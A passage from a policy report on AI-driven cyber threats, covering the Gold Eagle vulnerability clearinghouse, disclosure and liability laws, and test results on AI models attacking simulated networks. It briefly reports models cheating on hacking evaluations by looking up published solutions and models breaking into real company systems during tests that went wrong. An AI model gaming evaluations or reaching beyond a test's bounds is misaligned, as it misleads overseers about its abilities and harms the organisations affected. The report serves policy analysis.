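An effective clearinghouse will hold details of many serious flaws before patches exist. An intruder who stole them could attack thousands of organisations. Moussouris asked why anyone would hack more than a thousand software projects and companies if they could "hit the bug jackpot all in one place". She also cited a recent security lapse at CISA, whose keys to Amazon's cloud service had been in a public code repository for six months.

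Supporters can reply that dangerous collections already exist. Anthropic holds details of thousands of unpatched flaws, and large software makers keep their own lists. But Gold Eagle leaves those collections in place and copies some of their contents into a new one, which combines flaws from many finders.

Officials told reporters at the clearinghouse's launch that they were still building a way to share details of flaws without leaks, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. FDD recommends strict limits on access, continuous monitoring and a "zero-trust" design, which checks every request, even those from inside the network. These measures make theft harder, but they do not prevent leaks by people with authorized access.

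It is difficult to decide how many organisations to tell about a flaw before it is patched. Suppose a flaw takes six weeks to repair, and each organisation that knows about it has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking it each week. If ten organisations know, the chance of a leak before the patch is about 6%. If 200 know, it is about 70%. Warning every hospital early would help them prepare, but would also make criminals much more likely to hear of the flaw before there is a patch.

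Gold Eagle could reduce the risk by storing less. Participants can avoid duplicate scans without seeing the flaws, as long as they know which versions of which programs someone has already scanned, and with what model. Gold Eagle could also delete exploits once a maker has confirmed the problem, and limit each analyst to a few open cases.

The NSA's involvement raises a separate worry, because the agency also uses flaws for spying. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published an exploit the NSA had developed, and WannaCry used it to spread a month later. The US government has a procedure for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for intelligence work, and the White House's announcement does not rule out keeping flaws that companies send to Gold Eagle. A public promise to report every confirmed flaw to the software's maker would remove one reason for foreign companies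 and independent researchers to stay away.

Secrecy also has drawbacks for those outside the programme. The law firm Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) noted that the government had not said how long participants would keep findings secret, or whether a software maker could warn its own customers in the meantime. It was also unclear whether makers would commit to writing patches.

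### Overlap with other coordinators

Gold Eagle entered a crowded field. Industry had launched three coordination projects shortly before it, and CISA and CERT/CC had handled disclosure for years.

| Body | Who runs or supports it | Main job |
|---|---|---|
| Gold Eagle | Treasury, with CISA and the Defense Department | Takes in, checks and ranks AI-found flaws in bulk |
| VINCE | Carnegie Mellon's institute, with CISA's sponsorship | Handles private cases between finders, makers and coordinators |
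| Akrites | Linux Foundation, with support from Anthropic, Microsoft and others | Coordinates disclosure of open-source flaws |
| Athena | Chainguard, with Cisco, Cloudflare, JPMorgan Chase and others | Coordinates the handling of flaws found in open-source software |
| Lightwell | IBM and Red Hat | Sells fixes |

Noah Ringler, who used to lead AI policy at the Department of Homeland Security, questioned the need for a separate clearinghouse when the government could put more resources into existing ones. CISA replies that Gold Eagle supplements rather than replaces the work of companies and volunteers. The agency's guidance is to keep using VINCE for traditional disclosure.

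It is still unclear whom to tell first. A bank that belongs to Athena might report the login flaw to Athena, the volunteers and Gold Eagle to be safe, creating the duplicate reports that these projects are supposed to remove. Lorenc expects the coordinators to agree on "some flowchart about who you tell in what order", but they had not published one by August.

CISA has since announced a successor to VINCE, called VINCE-NT, for 17 September. It said that after 17 November anyone who wanted CISA to act on a report would have to use the new system. Finders can still reach CERT/CC through VINCE. A finder who misses the notice could therefore report a flaw through VINCE and wait for help from CISA, which no longer handles cases there.

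### Legal protection for those who report

Companies may keep flaws to themselves if reporting them creates legal trouble. If a bank reports the login flaw and suffers a break-in during the two months it takes to repair its own systems, its customers could use the report in court as evidence that the bank knew about the danger. In *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026), a cybersecurity lawyer warns that banks could face both lawsuits and trouble with regulators. Mary Alexander Myers of the law firm Jones Day told Global Finance that companies should assume regulators, opponents in court and insurers could obtain what they share.

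The main protection is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which is often called CISA 2015 but is separate from the agency's founding law. It shields companies from liability for sharing information about threats and defences, and gives them some protection from antitrust law and regulators. Its definition of a threat indicator includes a security vulnerability, so an ordinary report of a flaw should be covered.

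The law covers other information less clearly. FDD says Gold Eagle also relies on companies to share proprietary details, including how their models behave, and wants Congress to create similar protections for that information. Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) advises companies that are unsure whether the law covers them to look for protection in the terms of participation. Even full protection for the report might not help the bank in the example, because its customers would be suing over the slow repair.

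The law is temporary, and a senior official said at the launch that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" without its renewal. Congress had extended it in February only until the end of September, and the administration wanted ten more years. In September a temporary spending bill moved the expiry date to 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). In November banks, utilities and other industries asked for an extension through 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

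The administration agrees with its critics on this point, but only Congress can settle it. Unless Congress acts, a bank that reports a flaw on 12 December may not have the law's protection that it would have had on 10 December.

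## The view that agencies need stronger laws behind them

A clearinghouse can tell a software company about a flaw, but the company decides how much to spend on fixing it and preventing others. People who want stronger laws expect companies to keep spending too little as long as others pay for the damage. They want legal duties on those who make or run software, so that ignoring an agency's advice has legal consequences.

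### Who pays for a flaw

Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, has argued for years that the technology market gives companies too little reason to build secure products. In a 2024 speech, he said that companies know how to build them, but that value and cost still drive the market, which he called "the enemy of cybersecurity" (Infosecurity Magazine's *Current Market Forces Disincentivizing Cybersecurity, Says NCSC CTO*). In a 2025 blog post, he and a colleague wrote that customers, insurers, the government and wider society bear the cost of underinvestment, not vendors (The Record's *UK cyber agency pushes for 'strategic policy agenda' as government efforts stall*).

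In the Gatehouse example, suppose a thorough code review would cost the maker £200,000 and catch the missing length check. Without the review, there is a 10% chance that criminals exploit the flaw. An attack would cost customers £40 million but the maker only £500,000, because its licence terms exclude liability for damage. The expected loss is therefore £4 million for the customers and £50,000 for the maker, so the maker skips the review. If the law made it pay a tenth of its customers' losses, its expected loss would rise to £450,000 and the review would be worth paying for.

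AI could strengthen or weaken the case for a new law. If it triples the chance of an attack, the customers' expected loss rises to £12 million, but the maker's rises to only £150,000. If AI also cuts the cost of the review to £20,000, though, the maker has a reason to pay for it without a new law. Legal duties would then matter most for work that AI makes only a little cheaper, such as supporting the old software versions that hospitals still run.

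Whitehouse's argument is mainly about technology makers, but Horne addressed the organisations that use technology when he presented the NCSC's annual report in November 2026. "For decades, we have collectively got away with doing tech on the cheap," he said, referring to organisations that keep unsupported systems running and delay upgrades to save money, as Martin reports. A hospital that does this saves money every year, but patients bear much of the harm if an attack closes it. Horne warned executives that they would have to explain themselves to investors and customers after an attack, but this still leaves the decision about upgrading to them.

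Britain's experience with voluntary measures supports the case for stronger laws. Joseph Jarnecki of RUSI told The Record that makers of connected devices kept selling products with easily guessed default passwords until Parliament banned the practice. When the government launched a Cyber Resilience Pledge in July 2026, ministers wrote personally to every company in the FTSE 350, an index of large listed firms. Fewer than 15 signed up at the launch, according to Martin in *UK launches long-delayed National Cyber Action Plan*.

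The password ban is an easy case, however, because anyone can check whether a device has a default password. Defining secure code is much harder. American proposals to make software companies liable stalled for years over what standard of care the law should demand.

### Laws in the EU, Britain and Japan

The EU has put legal duties on product makers, and Britain is extending the duties it puts on service operators. Japan has given the state powers to act against attackers.

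| | EU Cyber Resilience Act | Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Japan's active cyber defence law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties or powers | Makers report exploited flaws and, later, must meet security standards | Operators manage risks and report serious incidents | Operators report incidents, and the state can disable attacking servers |
| Whom it binds | Makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU | Essential services, data centres, larger IT service providers and critical suppliers | Operators of critical infrastructure |
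| Who enforces it | National product regulators | 12 industry regulators | Ministries enforce the duties, and police and the armed forces act against servers |
| Status in December 2026 | Reporting duty in force since 11 September, main duties due in December 2027 | In its final stages in Parliament | Passed in May 2025, taking effect in stages until 2027 |

In the EU, a maker that learns attackers are using a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours. It files both on an online platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Each report normally goes to ENISA and a national response team at the same time, and the team passes it to other countries where the product is sold. The team can delay passing it on if spreading the details would be dangerous, for instance because there is no patch. ENISA analyses the reports but cannot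 issue fines. National regulators can fine a maker up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for an insecure product.

Suppose Gatehouse's maker hears of the first break-in on day 49. It must send the early warning by day 50 and also inform affected customers, although the Act sets no deadline in hours for informing them. If the maker tells the hospital promptly, the hospital can disconnect Gatehouse before the criminals encrypt its files on day 52. But the duty covers only flaws that attackers are already using, so it would not have applied when the researcher found the missing check, and it does not apply to most of the thousands of flaws that AI models are finding. Britain is outside the system, so the NCSC would depend on European partners or the maker to pass on the warning.

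The Act's main duties may do more to prevent flaws. From December 2027, makers must not sell products with known exploitable flaws, must test their products regularly, and must supply security updates for a support period that is normally at least five years. The testing duty is needed because a ban on known flaws alone would reward makers for not looking for them. As AI makes flaws easier to find, makers will have a harder time arguing that they could not have caught a simple mistake.

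*Britain.* The bill would extend regulations from 2018, which already cover services such as energy, water, transport and health, to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. ADS's *Updating the UK’s cyber security regulations* estimates that this would bring in about 1,000 service providers. Regulators could also designate critical suppliers. The bill puts no duties on software developers as such, so the hospital would have obligations but the company that wrote Gatehouse would not.

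A regulated organisation would have to send basic information about a serious incident within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) explains that the reports would go to the NCSC as well as the regulator. Data centres and digital and managed service providers would also have to tell any customers likely to be harmed by an incident. For example, an outside company running Gatehouse for the hospital would have to tell the hospital about a break-in that was likely to harm it.

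The bill would also raise the maximum fine. The present maximum is £17 million, which for many larger companies can be less than the cost of complying, according to the UK government's *Enforcement* (2025). As introduced, the bill sets the maximum for serious breaches at £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so it would rise for any company with a turnover above £425 million. A company with a turnover of £5 billion would face a maximum of £200 million, although later regulations will define turnover and could reduce that maximum.

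Fines cannot make anyone patch faster during an attack. A regulator has to give notice, hear the organisation's side and reach a decision, which the organisation can then appeal. The Gatehouse criminals encrypted the hospital's files only 12 days after the patch came out. The threat of a fine has to work earlier, for example when the hospital decides whether to buy a second server so that it can patch one while staff use the other. The threat is also a crude one to use against a public hospital, because a fine comes out of a budget for patients.

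Ministers have kept adding to the bill. In August they proposed measures including a possible ban on buying from risky vendors, Woollacott (2026) reports in *UK gov floats new essential services measures in Cyber Security and Resilience*. An amendment of 19 October would help the government understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Later regulations will set out its details, after consultation with industry. Peers have also debated personal liability for executives, according to SC Media UK's *UK peers debate personal liability for executives in cybersecurity bill*.

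The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November 2026, and the bill was due back in the Lords on 7 December. The law firm Travers Smith points out in *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* that many of the main reforms need secondary legislation, so passing the bill will not bring every duty into force.

Japan's 2025 law requires operators of critical infrastructure to tell the government about important equipment and to report incidents. It also lets the government analyse technical data, such as network addresses, from some internet traffic that crosses Japan's borders, but not the content of messages. If this reveals a server that attackers are using, the police can break into it and disable it, even abroad. The armed forces can do so in the most serious cases. An independent commission normally has to approve an operation first.

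In the Gatehouse example, Japanese police might disable the criminals' server on day 49 and give the hospital a few more days. But the flaw would still be there, and the criminals could rent another server and use AI agents to help set it up quickly. The disabled server might also belong to an innocent business abroad, with the criminals having hijacked it. Japan's approach can interrupt an attack under way, but it does little to change how much a maker spends on its code.

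### Making companies liable for insecure products

Regulators enforce the duties in these laws, but liability law lets a victim seek compensation without waiting for a regulator to act. The EU has revised its product liability rules to cover software and defects that arise from missing security updates, and member states had to adopt the revised rules by December 2026. Liability is strict, so a victim must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the maker was careless.

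Britain has only begun to consider this. Waller (2024), an NCSC official, listed a "liability framework" among possible market incentives on a presentation slide marked "not government policy". In the budget of 28 October 2026, the government promised to consult in 2027 on insecure technology and to "consider where liability for cyber breaches should sit". According to Martin (2026), this was the first formal pledge by a British government to examine the question, although it took up one bullet point in 166 pages. The government has not said whether it prefers lawsuits, legal duties on vendors or both.

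The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, is already consulting on a narrower change that would count software and AI systems as products under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. The Act covers death, injury and damage to private property, so the change could help an injured patient but not a company that lost production. The 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost the British economy an estimated £1.9 billion. Most of that was business losses that the Act does not cover, so a wider definition of a product would not be enough on its own to make vendors pay for such an attack.

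A liability law would also have to divide blame between makers and operators. Gatehouse's patch had been available for 12 days when criminals encrypted the hospital's files. If releasing a patch ended the maker's liability, the maker would have a strong reason to patch quickly but less reason to avoid the flaw. If the maker stayed liable forever, the hospital would have less reason to install the patch. A court could divide the loss according to how long the hospital waited and whether it had a good reason, but neither side would know the result in advance.

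Software companies have lobbied against such laws. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and Oracle, argues that the laws would stifle innovation. In November 2025 a House of Commons committee made a more modest proposal, asking ministers to turn the NCSC's voluntary code of practice for software security into a binding one, with penalties. Companies would then at least know in advance what they had to do.

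For now the government prefers persuasion. According to a version that Martin saw, the National Cyber Action Plan of 9 December 2026 creates no new legal duties except a ban on ransom payments by public bodies and some infrastructure operators. The government says it "will not hesitate to intervene further" if resilience falls short, but has not explained how it will judge that. RUSI, by contrast, wants ministers to shape the market more directly. Its *Rebooting the UK's Cyber Strategy* describes this as something earlier governments were unable or unwilling to do.

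### Whether companies would tell the agencies less

Horne prefers an NCSC without regulatory powers because companies bring lawyers when they talk to a regulator. A legal duty to report gets some information from companies that would otherwise say nothing, but the first report under the British bill needs only basic facts. The detail that helps an agency warn others may be embarrassing, such as an administrator's password that a hospital had not changed for six years. A lawyer would advise the hospital to leave that out for as long as possible.

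American aviation had the same problem in the 1970s. Pilots were reluctant to report mistakes to the Federal Aviation Administration, which could suspend their licences. Since 1976, NASA, which has no power over pilots, has collected the reports and removed the names. Regulation and candid reporting can coexist if the regulator isn't the body that collects the reports. A cyber agency can't copy the scheme exactly, because it has to know which hospital is under attack to help.

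### Whether reporting takes staff away from repairs

An organisation's two reports are due 24 and 72 hours after it discovers an attack, when its technicians are busiest. If the reports take 12 hours of work in total, a team of ten people working 12-hour days would spend about 3% of its 360 hours over those three days on them, while a water company's only technician would spend a third of his or her 36 hours.

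Overlapping laws make this worse. Many security chiefs already have to deal with both British and EU rules (Flack, 2026, *How CISOs Should Navigate a Growing UK-EU Cyber Compliance Squeeze*). A company that makes connected devices and also runs a regulated service in Britain could have to report one attack to several authorities. Governments could remove much of this work by accepting the same form. The British bill also helps by requiring little information on the first day and exempting small IT service providers.

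The number of reports may be a bigger problem than their length. The bill would also require reports of significant incidents that compromise a system without interrupting the service. These reports could warn the NCSC earlier, but if AI leads to many more break-ins, a low threshold would produce more reports than staff could read. Parliament cannot know the right threshold yet, which is a good reason to set it in regulations that ministers can change.

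### Whether liability would fall on volunteers

Two volunteers maintain the free login library that Gatehouse and 11 other products use. If they could be sued for a missing length check, they would be wise to stop publishing it, and the makers of all 12 products would lose the library.

The EU has largely avoided holding people responsible for software they give away. Its Cyber Resilience Act and its liability rules exclude free software that people supply outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a product it sells is responsible for the whole product, including the free software. Foundations that support open-source projects for commercial use have lighter duties under the Act and face no fines.

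The Act may help the volunteers. A maker that finds a flaw in a component must report it to whoever maintains the component and share any fix it has written. But 12 makers who are liable for the library may each send its volunteers a security questionnaire. The exemption is also less certain for a programmer who charges for support, since that can count as commercial activity. British ministers would need to settle such cases before extending liability to software.

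### Keeping the adviser and the regulator apart

To encourage companies to be candid, Britain has the NCSC advise them and leaves enforcement to industry regulators. Other countries combine the two jobs. Germany's cyber agency, the BSI, advises companies and also supervises operators of critical infrastructure. Its example shows that one agency can do both, but it doesn't show whether German companies hold more back as a result.

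Separating advice from regulation has drawbacks. Each of the twelve regulators needs people who understand both cybersecurity and its own industry, and an organisation's adviser and regulator can tell it different things. The UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) would also make the separation less complete, because compulsory reports would go to the NCSC too and the bill has a clause on sharing and using information. Companies will want to know which of their conversations with the NCSC could reach a regulator.

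The hardest case is when an adviser warns of a danger and gets no response. Suppose the NCSC finds the hospital's exposed Gatehouse server on day 41 and the hospital ignores the alert. If the NCSC tells the health regulator, other hospitals may refuse to let it scan inside their networks, but staying silent leaves patients at risk from a flaw the government knows about.

A published rule could reduce the conflict. The NCSC could promise to keep private anything an organisation tells it in confidence, and to report any dangerous server that is visible from the internet and still unpatched 14 days after an alert. Hospitals would know in advance what the NCSC would report, and the regulator would hear only about owners who had had time to act. In the Gatehouse example, the regulator would hear on day 55, three days after the criminals encrypted the hospital's files. With a shorter deadline,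 the regulator would have heard before the encryption, but the NCSC would also have to report hospitals that were still testing the patch.

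## Has AI changed attacks enough to justify a new role?

Legal duties, state-run defences and clearinghouses all cost money or extend the state's power, so the case for them depends partly on how much AI has changed attacks. The relevant evidence is what models can do in tests, what attackers do, and how much damage they cause. Criminals may never use an ability that a model shows in a test, and attacks can become more common without doing much more harm if most fail. By December 2026 models had made large gains in tests, and officials had reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but there were no good public figures on damage.

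### AISI's first simulated networks

AISI tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack by itself. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps to complete. Another, Cooling Tower, imitates the computers that control industrial equipment. Both networks are small, and nobody defends them. The model also starts inside the network, as if criminals had already broken into the hospital's Gatehouse server and only had to reach the patient records.

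AISI's *Cyber and Autonomous Systems* summarises a study that tested seven language models on two such ranges. In early 2026 the best model completed about half of the 32 steps on average, at roughly £65 an attempt, and the best single run reached 22. A half-finished attack is of little use to a criminal, although a skilled person could take over where the model stopped.

In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the cyber range The Last Ones. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in May a newer version of the model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and another range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. Anthropic had not released a new model in between, so an agency that tests a model only once can miss a large improvement.

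AISI also gives models shorter tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a website. It estimates how long an expert would need for each task, then works out the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, that length was 16 minutes. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, an almost sixfold increase each year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat the trend, but the tasks were too easy to show by how much. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

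Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, a group funded by AI developers, told a House subcommittee in June that the models' abilities followed a longstanding trend and were not an unexpected jump. He may be right, but a hospital falls behind even on the old trend, because its patching does not get twice as fast every five months.

### The Zero Energy test

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which AISI published on 1 December, reports results from a much harder range. AISI had built a weak route into earlier ranges for models to find, but it put none in Zero Energy. It spent five months building and securing the range with the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design.

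Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a network split into three parts, with a dedicated computer for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and attack-detection software on the machines. Each model started with a connection to the network but no password. It had to take control of the research department's Windows computers by recovering a scrambled form of the administrator's password. AISI gave it that goal and no other help.

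| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

OpenAI's models went from failing every time to succeeding every time in about four months, between the release of GPT-5.6 Sol in July and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the five months of human work some news reports compared with those five hours went into building the network, not attacking it. AISI has not published a time for human attackers on the same range.

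Both successful models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range to hold out much longer, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

Peter Haigh responded for the NCSC the same day in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) quotes his warning that the results are not "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today". But he thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, especially those without basic protections. He also wrote that any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date.

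### How Zero Energy differs from a defended network

Several features of the test helped the models. AISI had misconfigured a router, so the models could make their connections appear to come from inside the network and reach protected machines without breaking in first. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it worked badly in the simulation. The computers lacked security updates from September onwards.

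Other differences made the test harder than a real attack, so AISI calls the findings "a floor, not a ceiling". Zero Energy had no careless employees to trick and no forgotten servers from ten years ago. Nobody steered the models, and more time or better supporting software might have improved their results.

The most important difference is that nobody was watching. The median successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra lasted 15 hours, which would give an alert security team plenty of time to notice. Evidence from outside AISI suggests that models have become better at breaking in without becoming better at hiding. In September, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model scored 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two models scored 52% and 51% on avoiding detection. This helps a bank with staff on duty all night, but not a small water company where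 nobody checks the alerts until Monday.

Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra failed against fully hardened targets, but AISI saw the same model break into a range that AISI considered hardened. AISI's router mistake may explain part of the difference. Testers also have no agreed definition of "hardened". The National Academies found no widely accepted way to measure how well AI attacks or defends, so an agency cannot simply compare one tester's results with another's.

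Test scores can also be wrong because models cheat. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) checked the work of 22 models on hacking exercises and found cheating in 37% of the successful attempts. Some models had searched the internet for published solutions. Not counting successes that involved cheating, the average success rate fell from 41.5% to 26.1%. AISI kept Zero Energy off the internet, so the models tested on it could not look up answers.

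AISI also switched off the safeguards that normally make OpenAI's models refuse to help with attacks, so the public could not repeat the test with the ordinary product. This limitation probably won't last, because anyone can download an open model and run it without the developer's monitoring. Open models trail the leading ones by about four to six months, and the NCSC expects them to reach comparable ability in 2027.

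Attackers may not need the best model even now. Supporting software can give a weaker model tools, memory and a way to retry after mistakes. Constantin (2026), in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*, reports that only Claude Mythos broke into a live network in Booz Allen's test, until cheap supporting software closed the gap with other models. Agencies that watch only the newest models could therefore be late to warn about older ones.

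### Attacks before the autumn

For much of 2026, there were few confirmed cases of attackers using AI to find or exploit software flaws. In June, Sandra Joyce, who leads Google's threat intelligence group, told Congress that the group had confirmed only one case of an attacker developing a zero-day exploit with AI (Joyce, 2026, *Testimony of Sandra Joyce*). Google and the software's maker fixed the flaw before the criminals could use it widely. Joyce expected that attackers were already using other such exploits, but this was an inference.

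The security company Sysdig assessed an attack in July as the first documented case of an AI agent carrying out a ransomware attack from beginning to end. When its exploit failed, the agent rewrote it in 31 seconds, according to Aspen Digital, the technology programme of the Aspen Institute. The same month, OpenAI's models spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems during the test that went wrong.

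The Hugging Face break-in is better evidence that models can get into a working company than a simulation would be, but we can learn little from it about how often criminals use models this way. Google, Anthropic and Meta models also reached real systems during tests over the summer, and Martin reports that most of the break-ins used basic methods, such as exposed passwords.

On 22 September Martin wrote that software makers had issued record numbers of patches since June, but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November Horne said that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month. Martin said experts had still seen no matching rise in exploitation.

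Patch counts mainly show what defenders are doing with AI. If a software maker finds and fixes 500 old flaws before any criminal notices them, the number of patches rises sharply and customers who install them become safer. The surge in patches is therefore weak evidence of a coming surge in attacks, although attackers can also learn from each patch.

### The counts of autumn 2026

On 24 November the NCSC announced "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that organisations in several sectors had suffered incidents in which attackers combined software built for authorised security testing with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones. Artex, the tool attracting most attention, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October.

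This is strong evidence that attackers are using AI agents. The tools make a lot of noise on a network as they try one weakness after another, so investigators can often recognise them. But the NCSC gave no number, and a rise in AI-assisted attacks is not necessarily a rise in attacks. If a gang that attacked 100 companies a month by hand now attacks the same 100 with an agent, AI-assisted attacks rise from zero to 100 but the number of victims stays the same. Investigators could also undercount AI-assisted attacks, because they might attribute those made with a quieter tool to people.

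Three weeks before the NCSC's November finding, the experts saw no rise in exploitation. Both can be right, because the experts were looking for attacks on the newly discovered flaws, while the attackers in the NCSC's cases used old weaknesses, such as forgotten keys and unprotected connections between programs.

Reported breaches have risen sharply in Japan, but the link to AI is less certain. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. The daily rate rose nearly eightfold, from fewer than seven to about 52, which is unlikely to be chance.

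However, the Japanese figure counts reports, and one break-in can produce many. If criminals get into a company that runs online shops for 300 retailers, all 300 may have to report a breach. The regulator's total also covers attacks of every kind. People think many involved AI, but no published count separates those attacks from the rest. The figure covers only sixteen days, so a single campaign against one popular program could account for much of the rise.

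Newsweek reported that on 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. The FBI had already warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using Artex. The December warning is evidence that the attacks reach beyond careless small businesses, but "targeting" includes attempts that failed. Police also issue warnings when they have something useful to tell defenders, so the number of warnings is a poor guide to the number of attacks.

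The most likely explanation for the autumn reports is that cheap AI agents let attackers target many more organisations. The British evidence shows that attackers use these agents, and the Japanese figures show that reported breaches rose steeply at the same time. But this is an inference from two countries' evidence, and neither country has published both the total number of attacks and the share that involved AI.

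### The missing figures on damage

Damage does not rise in proportion to the number of attacks. Suppose attackers without AI try 1,000 organisations and break into 2% of them, or 20. With AI agents they try 10,000 but break into only 0.5%, or 50. Attempts have risen tenfold, but the number of victims has risen only two and a half times. If the extra victims are mostly small firms, total damage may have risen even less.

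Serious incidents were already increasing before models could complete AISI's ranges. *Joseph Jarnecki responds to the National Cyber Security Centre's annual review* (2025) notes that "highly significant" incidents, which seriously affect the government, the public or the economy, had risen by 50% in a year. A further rise in 2026 or 2027 would therefore not by itself show that AI was responsible.

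The NCSC's latest annual review, published in November 2026, also ends too early to include the marked rise that began in September 2026. It covers September 2025 to August 2026, as NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) shows. If the agency keeps to its usual timetable, the first annual figures to include the rise will appear in autumn 2027.

### What time to exploit measures

People who want a new role for the agencies often cite the shrinking time to exploit, which is the time between a flaw becoming public and the first known attack. The start date may be that of the maker's notice or of the CVE entry, and the end date depends on somebody noticing an attack. Criminals first used the Gatehouse flaw eight days after its disclosure. If the first victim had kept quiet and the next had reported an attack 12 days after the first, the data would show a time to exploit of 20 days.

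The most dramatic figure is from the Zero Day Clock, a public dashboard, which puts the mean time to exploitation at under one day. A few zero-days exploited long before disclosure can pull this mean down, as they can Mandiant's. If attackers exploit nine flaws 20 days after disclosure and a tenth 175 days before, the mean is half a day but the median is 20 days. Aspen Digital cites the dashboard's figure and adds that attackers exploit flaws "less than one day after disclosure, often within hours", which doesn't follow from the mean.

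The mean also depends on how the dashboard's makers treat early attacks. If they counted the tenth flaw as zero days instead of minus 175, the mean would be 18 days. Aspen Digital does not explain which method produced the figure. The dashboard measures the time to real attacks, so the mean excludes the great majority of flaws, which attackers never use.

Recent figures are also biased towards speed because the slower attacks on new flaws have not happened yet. Suppose attackers always exploit half of each year's flaws 10 days after disclosure and the other half after 400 days, so the true mean is 205 days. Six months after disclosure, the measured mean would be 10 days. A chart of each year's flaws would therefore show attackers getting faster towards the present even though their behaviour had not changed.

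These problems help to explain how one source can report less than a day while VulnCheck reports a median of 80 days for the first half of 2026. The trend still seems real, since several firms with different methods have found a fall. AI can plausibly speed up the work of turning a patch into an exploit, but it can't be the only cause, because Mandiant's mean had already fallen to about five days for flaws from 2023, when models were much worse at this work.

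For the agencies, the variation in how quickly attackers exploit flaws matters more than the average. VulnCheck found that attackers had used about 23% of exploited flaws on or before the day the flaws were published. Advice to patch faster cannot prevent those attacks, though it can stop later ones. If attackers take months to exploit a flaw, the hospital's 25 days may be fast enough.

### Forecasts to 2028

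The NCSC expects the threat to grow. NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026) looks ahead to 2028, and NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, reports that the forecast includes ransomware. The agency used "highly likely" about AI-powered malware, which means a probability of roughly 80% to 90% on the British intelligence assessors' scale. It considers AI unlikely to change what attackers want, but highly likely to make them faster, more efficient and able to attack more targets.

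The NCSC's earlier forecasts are hard to verify. In an older assessment, the agency judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of attacks over two years, and that the threat to 2025 would come from improvements to existing methods. Its 2025 review reported that nationally significant incidents had more than doubled, but nobody knows how many would have happened without AI.

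A later NCSC assessment predicted a "digital divide" by 2027 between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large number that do not. The attacks of autumn 2026 fit that prediction fairly well. The agency also warned that the time from a flaw's discovery to its use in attacks, already down to days, could shrink to hours, according to City AM's *AI risks creating a cyber crunch for the UK's national infrastructure*. That warning will be hard to check unless the agency specifies which flaws it means and whether it counts from discovery or disclosure.

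The National Academies' experts similarly expect attackers to gain first, because AI shortens an attacker's work more easily than a defender's, and they foresee a period of elevated risk. Restricting the best models might help for a while, but they doubt it would work for long. They think AI could eventually favour defenders, who can watch and repair their own systems continuously. The consultation was rapid and relied on expert judgement, so it offers reasons for these expectations but no new count of attacks.

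The NCSC nevertheless maintains that established good practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen. This can be true even if AI helps attackers a great deal, because AI can help them find poorly protected systems faster without making standard defences ineffective.

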